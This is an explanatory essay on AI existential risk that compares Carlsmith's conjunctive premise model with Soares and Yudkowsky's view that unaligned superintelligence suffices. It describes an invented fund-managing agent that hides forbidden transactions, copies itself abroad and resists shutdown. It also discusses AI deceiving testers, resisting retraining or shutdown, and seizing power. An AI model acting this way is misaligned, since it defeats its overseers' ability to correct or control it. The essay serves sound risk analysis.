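# The conditions for an AI catastrophe: unaligned capability, competitive haste, open-ended goals and slow governance

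## The four conditions and what it means to call one necessary

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's ability to shape its own future. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how it would happen, but most accounts combine the same four conditions: very capable AI that doesn't do what people intend, developers in a hurry, systems that pursue open-ended goals in the real world, and governance that arrives too late. If a catastrophe needs all four, then removing any one would prevent it.

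Here is an invented case that meets all four conditions. A company builds an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, rather than only answering questions) and puts it in charge of an investment fund. The company instructs it to grow the fund, with no end date and no cap on the money or computing power it may use. A rival is weeks away from launching something similar, so the company cuts its safety testing from three months to two weeks. The shortened tests miss that the agent learned in training to hide transactions its owners would forbid. The country's financial regulator can inspect banks but has no authority over AI agents, and a bill to change this is still in committee. Over the next few years, the agent buys its way into power companies, payment networks and data centres, and runs copies of itself in a dozen countries. When the owners finally try to shut it down, neither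 they nor anyone else can do it.

### The conditions one by one

*Unaligned capability* is AI that could gain great power in the world and whose goals or behaviour conflict with what people intend. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes an AI that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but instead learned to circle around collecting points. That system was misaligned but harmless, because it could only steer a boat in a game. The agent in the invented case has both the misalignment (the hidden transactions) and the capability.

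*Competitive haste* is pressure from rivals, whether companies or states, to build and deploy AI before anyone knows it is safe. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in 2023, its chief executive Satya Nadella said that "a race starts today", and within days the Bing chatbot was threatening users. The timing doesn't prove that haste caused the threats, but it's the kind of sequence people have in mind when they worry about competition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes leading AI companies as still under pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast.

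*Open-ended optimisation* means pursuing a goal through real-world actions with no built-in limit on time, scope or resources. A month after GPT-4's release, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of "destroying humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, the agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets to influence people, but failed because it lacked the ability. Even a harmless-sounding goal such as "grow the fund" can be open-ended, because it has no stopping point, unlike "translate this letter".

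*Governance lag* is the delay between a new AI capability and the rules, oversight and institutions able to manage it. Older technologies have had the same problem. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans believing they were safe, and scientists found only later that they deplete the ozone layer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses a related idea as a gap, G(t) = A(t) − C(t), where A is what AI systems can do that has real consequences and C is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The paper notes that a widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. A delay in months is a cruder idea, but it can be measured, whereas A and C have no agreed unit.

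### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Estimates of the chance of AI "doom" vary widely. Axios reports estimates of 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Much of this is real disagreement, but some of it may be because people define "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

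Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent human disempowerment: people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

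The invented case ends in disempowerment if nobody ever regains control from the agent, even if nobody dies. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses nearly the same categories: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia". The last is a bit broader than disempowerment by AI because it would also cover a permanent tyranny run by humans. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is too narrow a definition because it leaves out other cases that people who study these risks care about.

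A disaster can be enormous without reaching any of these endpoints. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for ways AI could kill everyone, and described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team found two routes that it couldn't dismiss. One was engineered pathogens combined with some way of reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The other was the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon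 dioxide.

All of this concerns survival, and survivors might or might not rebuild. Two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures, depending on whether knowledge and the ability to coordinate survive. So a claim of permanence needs more than evidence that the disaster would be terrible. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the chance of a disaster by the chance that it then ends in one of the three endpoints. With made-up numbers, a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster and a 5% chance that it ends this way give 0.5%. The total must also include the chance of reaching an endpoint without a disaster, as would happen in gradual disempowerment, where people slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles.

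### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and risk factors

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. Each is a *necessary condition*, because without it there is no fire. None is a *sufficient condition*, which would produce a fire whatever else is true. A spark in an empty concrete room, for example, does nothing. All three together, in the right mixture, do produce a fire. A drought is a *risk factor* because it makes fire more likely, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Forests sometimes burn in wet years and often don't burn in dry ones.

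*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's version of this last idea, the existential risk factor. An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity's prospects by itself but could push the countries involved to build or use worse weapons.

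*Chapter 2 Theory*, part of a book on a research method called necessary condition analysis, gives a simple test for necessity, which is to try to imagine the outcome without the condition. Strictly speaking, the spark fails this test, because sunlight through a lens can also start a fire. A fire needs heat, and a spark is one way of supplying it. The book's own example is an apple pie, which needs apples but not green ones. Whether a condition counts as necessary therefore depends partly on how broadly someone has described it.

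Whether a condition is necessary also depends on the route to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes J. L. Mackie's example of a house fire. A short circuit will burn the house down if there is oxygen and there are no sprinklers. So will an arsonist with petrol, if there is oxygen, or a burning tree that falls on the house. The short circuit isn't necessary, because the fire could start in another way, and it isn't sufficient, because sprinklers could put the fire out. But the house can't burn down by the short-circuit route without it. Mackie called this an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

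Many claims that an AI catastrophe "requires" something are probably claims of this kind. It's hard to imagine an AI takeover without unaligned capability, if a takeover means that AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people who built and use them. But a terrorist group could design a pathogen with an AI that does exactly what the group intends. Other routes don't involve competitive haste. The Center for AI Safety points to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk as catastrophes that happened when competitive pressure was low. None of them came near an existential catastrophe, so they only show that serious accidents can happen without strong competitive pressure.

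Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even the AI of 2022 could raise existential risk, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states, without any unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks). Sienicki and Sienicki list dangerous properties of AI systems, including capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, but caution that the list is not a universal checklist. People can do severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy, and a system could have every property on the list without causing a catastrophe.

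The list of necessary conditions also depends on which outcome is meant. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. The objective of causing extinction isn't necessary for permanent disempowerment, since an AI could hold power over people without killing them.

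Even for extinction, that item is open to dispute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability) makes bioweapons and drones and everyone dies. The AI in this model only needs the competence to carry out plans that end in catastrophe, and doesn't need to intend one. Vermeer would presumably reply that somebody has to go after the survivors, and that this doesn't happen by accident. That seems right for the pathogens but weaker for the greenhouse gases, because an AI that made them for some unrelated purpose would heat the planet just as much.

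### Conditions that are true by definition

The more broadly someone describes a condition, the easier it is to call it necessary, and at some point the claim becomes empty. If "governance lag" just means that governance failed to prevent the disaster, then every disaster has governance lag by definition, whatever governments did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives a similar example: if Penelope remembers giving a lecture, the lecture must be in the past. This follows from the meaning of "remember" and doesn't explain how memory works.

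Each of the four conditions can be defined so loosely that calling it necessary is trivial. To avoid this, each needs a definition that would let someone check for it before any disaster and possibly find it absent.

| Condition | Empty version | Version that could turn out false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned capability | The AI did something catastrophic that nobody wanted | A system able to gain great power acts, in tests or in use, against what its developers and users intend |
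| Competitive haste | The developer released the AI before it was safe | A developer cuts or skips safety work because a rival is close |
| Open-ended optimisation | The AI pursued its goal far enough to cause a catastrophe | The system acts in the world on a goal with no limit on time, scope or resources |
| Governance lag | Governance failed to prevent the catastrophe | A capability is in use and no public body yet has the power to inspect it or stop it |

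Under the right-hand definitions, a catastrophe could happen without governance lag. A well-staffed regulator with full legal powers could inspect a dangerous system in good time and wrongly approve it.

A condition can also be necessary in the ordinary causal sense without explaining much. Every house fire needs oxygen, but every house has oxygen, so investigators look at the wiring. Mackie calls the background that an explanation holds fixed the "causal field". If rules lag behind nearly every new technology, governance lag may be part of this background, like oxygen, and would then be a poor guide to which technologies are dangerous. It could still be worth removing, just as a fire blanket puts out a small fire by cutting off the air.

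### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

In a *conjunctive argument*, catastrophe requires several things all to go wrong, so it is no more likely than the least likely of them. In a *disjunctive argument*, any one of several failures is enough, so catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely of them. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument has six premises, as a conjunctive example and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a disjunctive one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a more recent conjunctive treatment, breaks a fast AI catastrophe into a chain of six conditions.

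The form of an argument doesn't settle much. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, points out that anyone can rewrite any event as a conjunction or a disjunction, and that a list of ten requirements is no comfort if each is 99% likely. It treats the risk from a single AGI project as conjunctive and fairly low (about 5% for the first one), but it counts every later project as another chance to fail and estimates the overall risk at about 25%.

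Most positions on how many of the four conditions a catastrophe needs are close to one of four views. Carlsmith and others hold that many things must go wrong together. Soares is closer to thinking that unaligned superintelligence is enough, because careful developers and good regulators could not stop such a system once it existed. Other researchers worry more about competition. They think people could lose their influence if companies and states race to hand decisions to AI, even if no system goes rogue. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to manage it, so the four conditions might never occur together.

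## The view that many things must go wrong together

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives each a probability and multiplies them to get about 5%. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and included numbers mainly so that critics could say where they disagreed. He chose 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the premises come true.

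The argument covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith focuses on power because other kinds of harm are easier to stop. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist. A power-seeking AI system might, and it could be better at strategy than the people trying to stop it.

### The systems the argument is about

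The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
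- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, including what would happen if it tried to stop them switching it off.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective of its own. But several simple systems can together form an APS system. One might generate plans for a company, a second predict the earnings from each, a third check that they are legal, and a fourth assign the tasks.

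This requires less than superintelligence or even AGI. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI improves very suddenly or that a single system takes over the world. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no single human rules the planet, and people could lose control of theirs to many competing AI systems in the same way.

### The six premises

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows which of the four conditions comes closest to each premise.

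| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Closest condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Unaligned capability (the capability part) |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Competitive haste, in part |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Unaligned capability (the alignment part) |
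| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Unaligned capability and competitive haste |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Governance lag, in part |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None (a judgement about value) |

The first number is a forecast of AI progress. The second rests mainly on the usefulness of planning and understanding other people, which running a business or a research programme seems to require. Carlsmith left 20% for doubt because people have often been wrong about which abilities a machine needs for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, turned out to need much less understanding of the world than one might have guessed.

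The third premise depends on a distinction between two standards of alignment. A *fully* aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation, while a *practically* aligned system only has to avoid doing so in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult but is much less sure about practical alignment, because developers can also limit what a system can do, monitor it closely and keep it out of situations where it might seek power. The premise also requires that the dangerous systems look worth using. People would not buy a cleaning robot that kept killing cats, so the worry is about systems that pass their tests, either because they deceive the testers or because real use brings situations that the tests didn't cover.

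People might deploy a system like that because it would be useful, even if they knew the danger. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps design vaccines and election strategies in return for food. Even if everyone knew that the chimps might seize power given the chance, somebody with a pandemic to stop or an election to win would want to use them. But people also have incentives to avoid causing harm, which is part of the reason for the 35% chance that premise 4 is false. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion directly, and a trillion-dollar failure would be far worse for whoever caused it.

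Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control. To take control, AI systems might need money, computing power, human helpers and a way to hide what they were doing, and the people resisting them would have AI too. Carlsmith slightly doubts the sixth premise because the AI systems might create a good future anyway, though he doesn't think intelligence alone would lead them to good goals.

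The table has no separate row for open-ended optimisation. Agentic planning is a weaker requirement, because a system that plans a single task and then stops would still meet it. But open-ended goals make several premises more likely. A system with long-term goals has a reason to behave well in testing so that its developers will deploy it. The underlying idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this thesis mathematically.

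### Where competition and governance come in

Competition makes several of the premises more likely to be true, although a race between developers is not itself a premise. Competition strengthens the incentives in premise 2, because an army or company that refuses to use strategic AI could lose to one that does. Even without rivals, there would be incentives such as profit or curing diseases.

Competition also affects the decision to deploy. A developer that releases a risky system suffers only part of the harm if things go wrong, much as a power station suffers little of the harm from its carbon emissions. If a rival is close behind, the developer can also lose its lead by spending time on safety. It may then accept more risk, which puts pressure on the rival to do the same. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first to market without abandoning safety,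 possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers keep them from letting safety standards fall too far.

Once systems start misbehaving, competition matters again through the *alignment tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of a riskier one. If the tax is high, careful developers fall behind, and so do people trying to use aligned AI to defend themselves against misaligned AI. This is one reason why each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises. If incentives are strong enough to make premise 2 true, a reckless deployment is also more likely.

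Governance is even less prominent, and comes in mostly through what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice the unintended power-seeking and stop it. He expects "warning shots", where weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission while they are still easy to stop. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on a ban. Such restraint has precedents, since nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and ethical objections have held back human cloning.

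He gives three reasons not to rely on warning shots. First, people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. For example, a developer that penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that get caught. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting what humans will detect, so warnings could become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions were still causing harm decades later.

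Governance lag is therefore a risk factor in this argument, not a necessary condition. Slow governments make premises 4 and 5 more likely, but governments that acted quickly could also fail if nobody knew how to make the systems safe.

### Why 5% is a lower bound

Carlsmith gives examples of how a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. A dangerous system could escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to deploy it, so it wouldn't need to look attractive to deploy. Scientists could build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that fall short of the APS definition could also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

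The 5% estimate also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't involve AI seeking power, such as one in which AI does exactly what a dictator wants. Most of the premises are necessary only for one route to catastrophe, just as the short circuit in Mackie's example is necessary only for one way the house could catch fire.

This makes 5% a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and they are very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried a version with only three premises, because a common objection is that multiplying many stages tends to push the answer too low. The premises were that APS systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). This again gives about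 5%, but he deliberately chose numbers consistent with the longer version, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Other ways of dividing up the argument

The argument can also be made in a deductive form, without numbers. One such version has five steps and a deadline of 2100:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, somebody will.
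3. If such AI exists, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The fifth step is nearly true by definition, because "could" in the first step means that the AI would succeed if it tried. The first step therefore implicitly assumes that anything people did to defend themselves would fail. Carlsmith's version makes the defences easier to see, because it has separate premises for whether there is a large failure (the fourth) and whether anybody stops it (the fifth).

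Steps 2 to 4 also need only one bad case, so they become more likely with every new developer, even though the argument as a whole needs every step to hold. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of building a misaligned system of this kind. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice developers use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the figure. The first system of this kind might also be aligned and able to stop later misaligned ones, but this would require a careful developer, a fairly easy alignment problem and a very powerful system.

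Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for a catastrophe caused by AI acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Capability, autonomy and strategic competence roughly match the properties of Carlsmith's APS systems. Access and persistence are not part of his definition, although he discusses similar things, such as hacking and self-copying, as ways a system might gain power. The biggest difference is that Sienicki and Sienicki make weak safeguards a separate condition, while Carlsmith's premises leave them implicit.

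Sienicki and Sienicki decline to multiply these conditions into a single formula for AI risk, because the importance of each one depends on the route to catastrophe. They also describe a sequence of barriers that would have to fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery. Catastrophe by any one route therefore requires several failures, but the total risk includes all the routes. This seems a better way to think about AI catastrophe in general than a single formula, though it doesn't produce a number for the risk.

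### Each premise is a place to intervene

The view is appealing in practice largely because making any one premise false would block this route, so nobody has to solve the whole problem. Companies could weaken premise 2 by using collections of specialised systems and having humans do some of the steps. Alignment research addresses premise 3. Testing, regulation and liability could stop the deployments in premise 4, and better monitoring and international agreements could contain the failures in premise 5.

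Halving any factor in a product halves the result. Cutting premise 3 from 40% to 20% would reduce the 5.1% to about 2.6%, and so would cutting premise 4 from 65% to 32.5%. It makes sense to work on whichever premise is easiest to reduce, even if another looks more alarming. However, this only reduces the risk from the route that the premises describe. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking an essential step, or barrier, makes that route less likely, but that we can't tell much about the total risk until someone has checked the alternatives.

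Carlsmith's 2021 argument didn't discuss what to do about the risk, but his later *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* groups the options into three "security factors": safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Capability restraint means limiting or halting the development of the most advanced AI, and it is the only one of the three that acts directly on premise 1.

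### What has changed since 2021

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the individual premises. Some of the old numbers are now out of date, especially the 65% for premise 1. By late 2026, AI agents were doing research, engineering and hacking on their own, in some cases better than human experts. It's debatable whether any of them fully qualifies as an APS system, since Carlsmith meant systems that could automate such tasks almost completely. But it is now hard to see what would delay APS systems past 2070, other than a global ban or a disaster that stopped technological progress.

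The 80% for premise 2 also looks too low, because companies are spending enormous sums to build AI agents. The main remaining doubt is whether some other kind of system will do the same work better. If premises 1 and 2 are both certain and the other numbers stay the same, the total rises from 5% to about 10%.

The other numbers should probably change, though. One reason for giving premise 3 only 40% was that researchers might have 50 years to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time. The probability of premise 4 could rise or fall, depending on how well companies and governments respond to warning shots. Some of the expected ones have arrived, since developers have now seen their own agents deceive people and break out of test environments.

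The newest and vaguest estimate comes from Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which puts a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's future. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and said the warning applied to its work too. He gave no time frame or breakdown by premise and didn't limit the figure to power-seeking, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5%. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best available plan depends on either luck or getting less powerful AI systems to solve the problem.

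Premises 1 and 2 are close to settled and premise 6 is at 95%, so nearly all the disagreement is about whether alignment is hard, whether somebody deploys a dangerous system anyway, and whether people can stop it afterwards. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for these three premises multiply to about 10%. Someone who put each of them at 90% would get a total risk of about 70% from the same six premises.

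## The view that unaligned superintelligence is enough

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives numbers in that range. He and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. They think unaligned superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, without three further conditions, and that any superintelligence built with today's methods would be unaligned.

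### Why developers can't choose the goals

An AI model starts as billions of random numbers. Training adjusts them slightly, billions of times over, so that the model's outputs score better. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without knowing anything about DNA. The resulting system works, but its developers can't determine its goals by inspecting the numbers.

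Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process selects for useful behaviour, and that the goals behind the behaviour can be almost anything. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts. They don't do it as part of a plan to have offspring, which would take a much more sophisticated brain. Humans came to like sugar in a similar way, because sweetness used to be a good sign of nutrition. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories.

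A developer who rewards an AI for answers that people rate as helpful might get an AI that tries to help or one that tries to get good ratings, since both fit the training data. The second kind could become deadly once it has more options, such as drugging people so that they express approval.

MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, argues that testing can't settle whether a superintelligence is aligned. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted to take over would behave well until it could succeed, so developers might not discover that it was unaligned until it was too late to stop it.

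Carlsmith doesn't find the comparison with evolution especially strong, as he explained in replies to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Developers, unlike evolution, can look for misaligned goals and change the training to avoid them. This seems a fair objection, but it doesn't solve the testing problem, because developers can only correct the goals they detect.

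### Why capability brings goal pursuit

The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in the way, but it keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must be similar, because such projects keep running into obstacles. The system has to keep steering the world towards a particular outcome, but it doesn't need feelings or desires to do so.

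*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another of the book's supplements, discusses what kind of AI could cure various diseases. An AI with good intuitions about drugs might be enough to cure Alzheimer's. Curing ageing would probably take a system that works out what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and carries on when they fail. Companies want systems that can do this work, so they will keep training AI to be more persistent.

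On this view, open-ended optimisation comes with superintelligence, so it isn't a separate condition. Instrumental convergence would then give the system a reason to resist being switched off or retrained to have different goals.

This argument has a gap, though, because a system can be persistent and still have limits on time, scope or resources. A builder can be relentless about finishing a bridge and still stop once it is built. To close the gap, MIRI must also claim that developers can't reliably give a system a stopping point, which depends on the earlier argument that they can't choose its goals.

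### Why people would lose

The system could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone. Most people would like orangutans to thrive, but humans still destroy their forests for the land. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people similarly, since they use resources it could use and might build a rival. Even if it didn't see people as a threat, waste heat from its fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. This is similar to the greenhouse-gas route that Vermeer's team couldn't dismiss.

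MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, and so do about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments wouldn't speed up by the same factor, but it expects the system to compensate by planning carefully, using simulations and building very small machines that work quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the system would win, but they expect it to, just as you can expect to lose to the chess engine Stockfish without being able to predict its moves.

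This comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent and can see the whole board, while an AI might start with few resources and know much less about its situation. MIRI replies that the real world is worse for the defenders than chess because it allows many more kinds of attack. Lawfare's review of the book concludes that the question is still open, as are the questions of how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

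### What happens to haste and governance

On this view, competitive haste and governance lag mainly affect who builds superintelligence and when. MIRI thinks the result would be the same whether the builder was a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Good regulators could prevent a catastrophe by stopping anyone from building the system, but they couldn't do much afterwards.

Soares's 2021 comments give haste a larger role than the book's title suggests. He expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect it to be the hardest technical problem people had ever faced. For example, a team might release a system it knew was unsafe because a foreign government already had a copy of the code and was using it recklessly. He also said he would be much more optimistic if AGI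 came after 2070. If time matters that much, haste helps explain why the superintelligence would be unaligned, even though it adds little to the danger once the system exists.

### Where 77% and 5% come from

Soares gave his own probabilities for the shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. The last column of this table shows how Carlsmith's total of about 5% changes when Soares's number replaces Carlsmith's for one premise at a time.

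| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look worth deploying | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | |

Timing explains very little of the gap. Soares argued that AI had already done most of what sceptics used to call impossible, such as image recognition and Go. Carlsmith thought that some task might still turn out to be very hard, as emulating the brain has. Progress since 2021 favours Soares, but even if Carlsmith had put the timing premise at 100%, his overall estimate would only have been 7%.

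The disagreement about alignment is larger. Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with weaker systems that already show the real problem, and to withdraw systems that misbehave. Soares thinks people under pressure will deploy systems that don't even look safe. In one of his examples, a team finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans stop appearing, and goes ahead. Carlsmith replied that a discovery like that would cause a much bigger reaction, though he was less sure about subtler warning signs.

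Soares and Carlsmith differ most over what happens after a dangerous system is deployed. Soares doubted that many systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because small improvements in thinking can produce large jumps in what a system can do. He expected that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do a lot that a million hours by six-year-olds wouldn't. Carlsmith pointed out that technologies such as aeroplanes improved gradually, but he had some sympathy with the argument and considered changing his numbers in response.

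Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how people would respond to a disaster short of extinction. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that it might, but thought an AI capable of killing that many people could probably kill everyone.

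Some of the gap may come from definitions. Soares based his numbers on his own idea of a dangerous AI system rather than Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, and he suspected that the systems he had in mind were scarier.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. Three premises at 80% each multiply to 51%, but six multiply to 26%. If people tend to give moderate probabilities to whatever they are asked about, a longer list of premises will produce a lower answer.

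The multiplication is correct, but it is a mistake to keep the same 80% for each half after splitting a premise in two. If the two halves together are equivalent to the original premise, each needs a probability of about 89%, given that the earlier premises are true. Six premises at 89.4% multiply to 51% again.

*Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers for the two remaining stages implied at most 25%. If Trump passed the first four stages, he was probably a strong candidate, so the later probabilities should have been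 much higher. The sixth stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky advises against using this kind of reasoning at all.

Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the same mistake. When he tried the six-premise version, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. This is lower than his 77% for three premises, as he had predicted, and he thought both numbers were too low. But the eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, which seems to come mostly from their different beliefs about alignment and recovery.

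Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to split the prediction into parts, because a single premise would hide how many unlikely things have to happen. He thought three premises was close to the minimum for AI, since powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. Someone could reasonably be unsure about each of these for different reasons. For instance, knowing how soon AGI will arrive is little help in judging how hard alignment is.

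He agreed that some common cause, such as general incompetence or a very fast jump in capability, might make several premises true together. He proposed making that cause a premise and giving it a probability. This seems better than Yudkowsky's advice, because a single overall guess can also hide a mistake.

### Many ways to fail

Soares suggested looking at what has to go right for humanity to survive. He supposed that surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He stressed that these weren't his real estimates.

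If survival requires all of these things, failure in any one of them is enough for catastrophe, which makes the argument disjunctive. Soares's 2022 version has a longer list, which includes managers who can tell a real alignment solution from a fake one.

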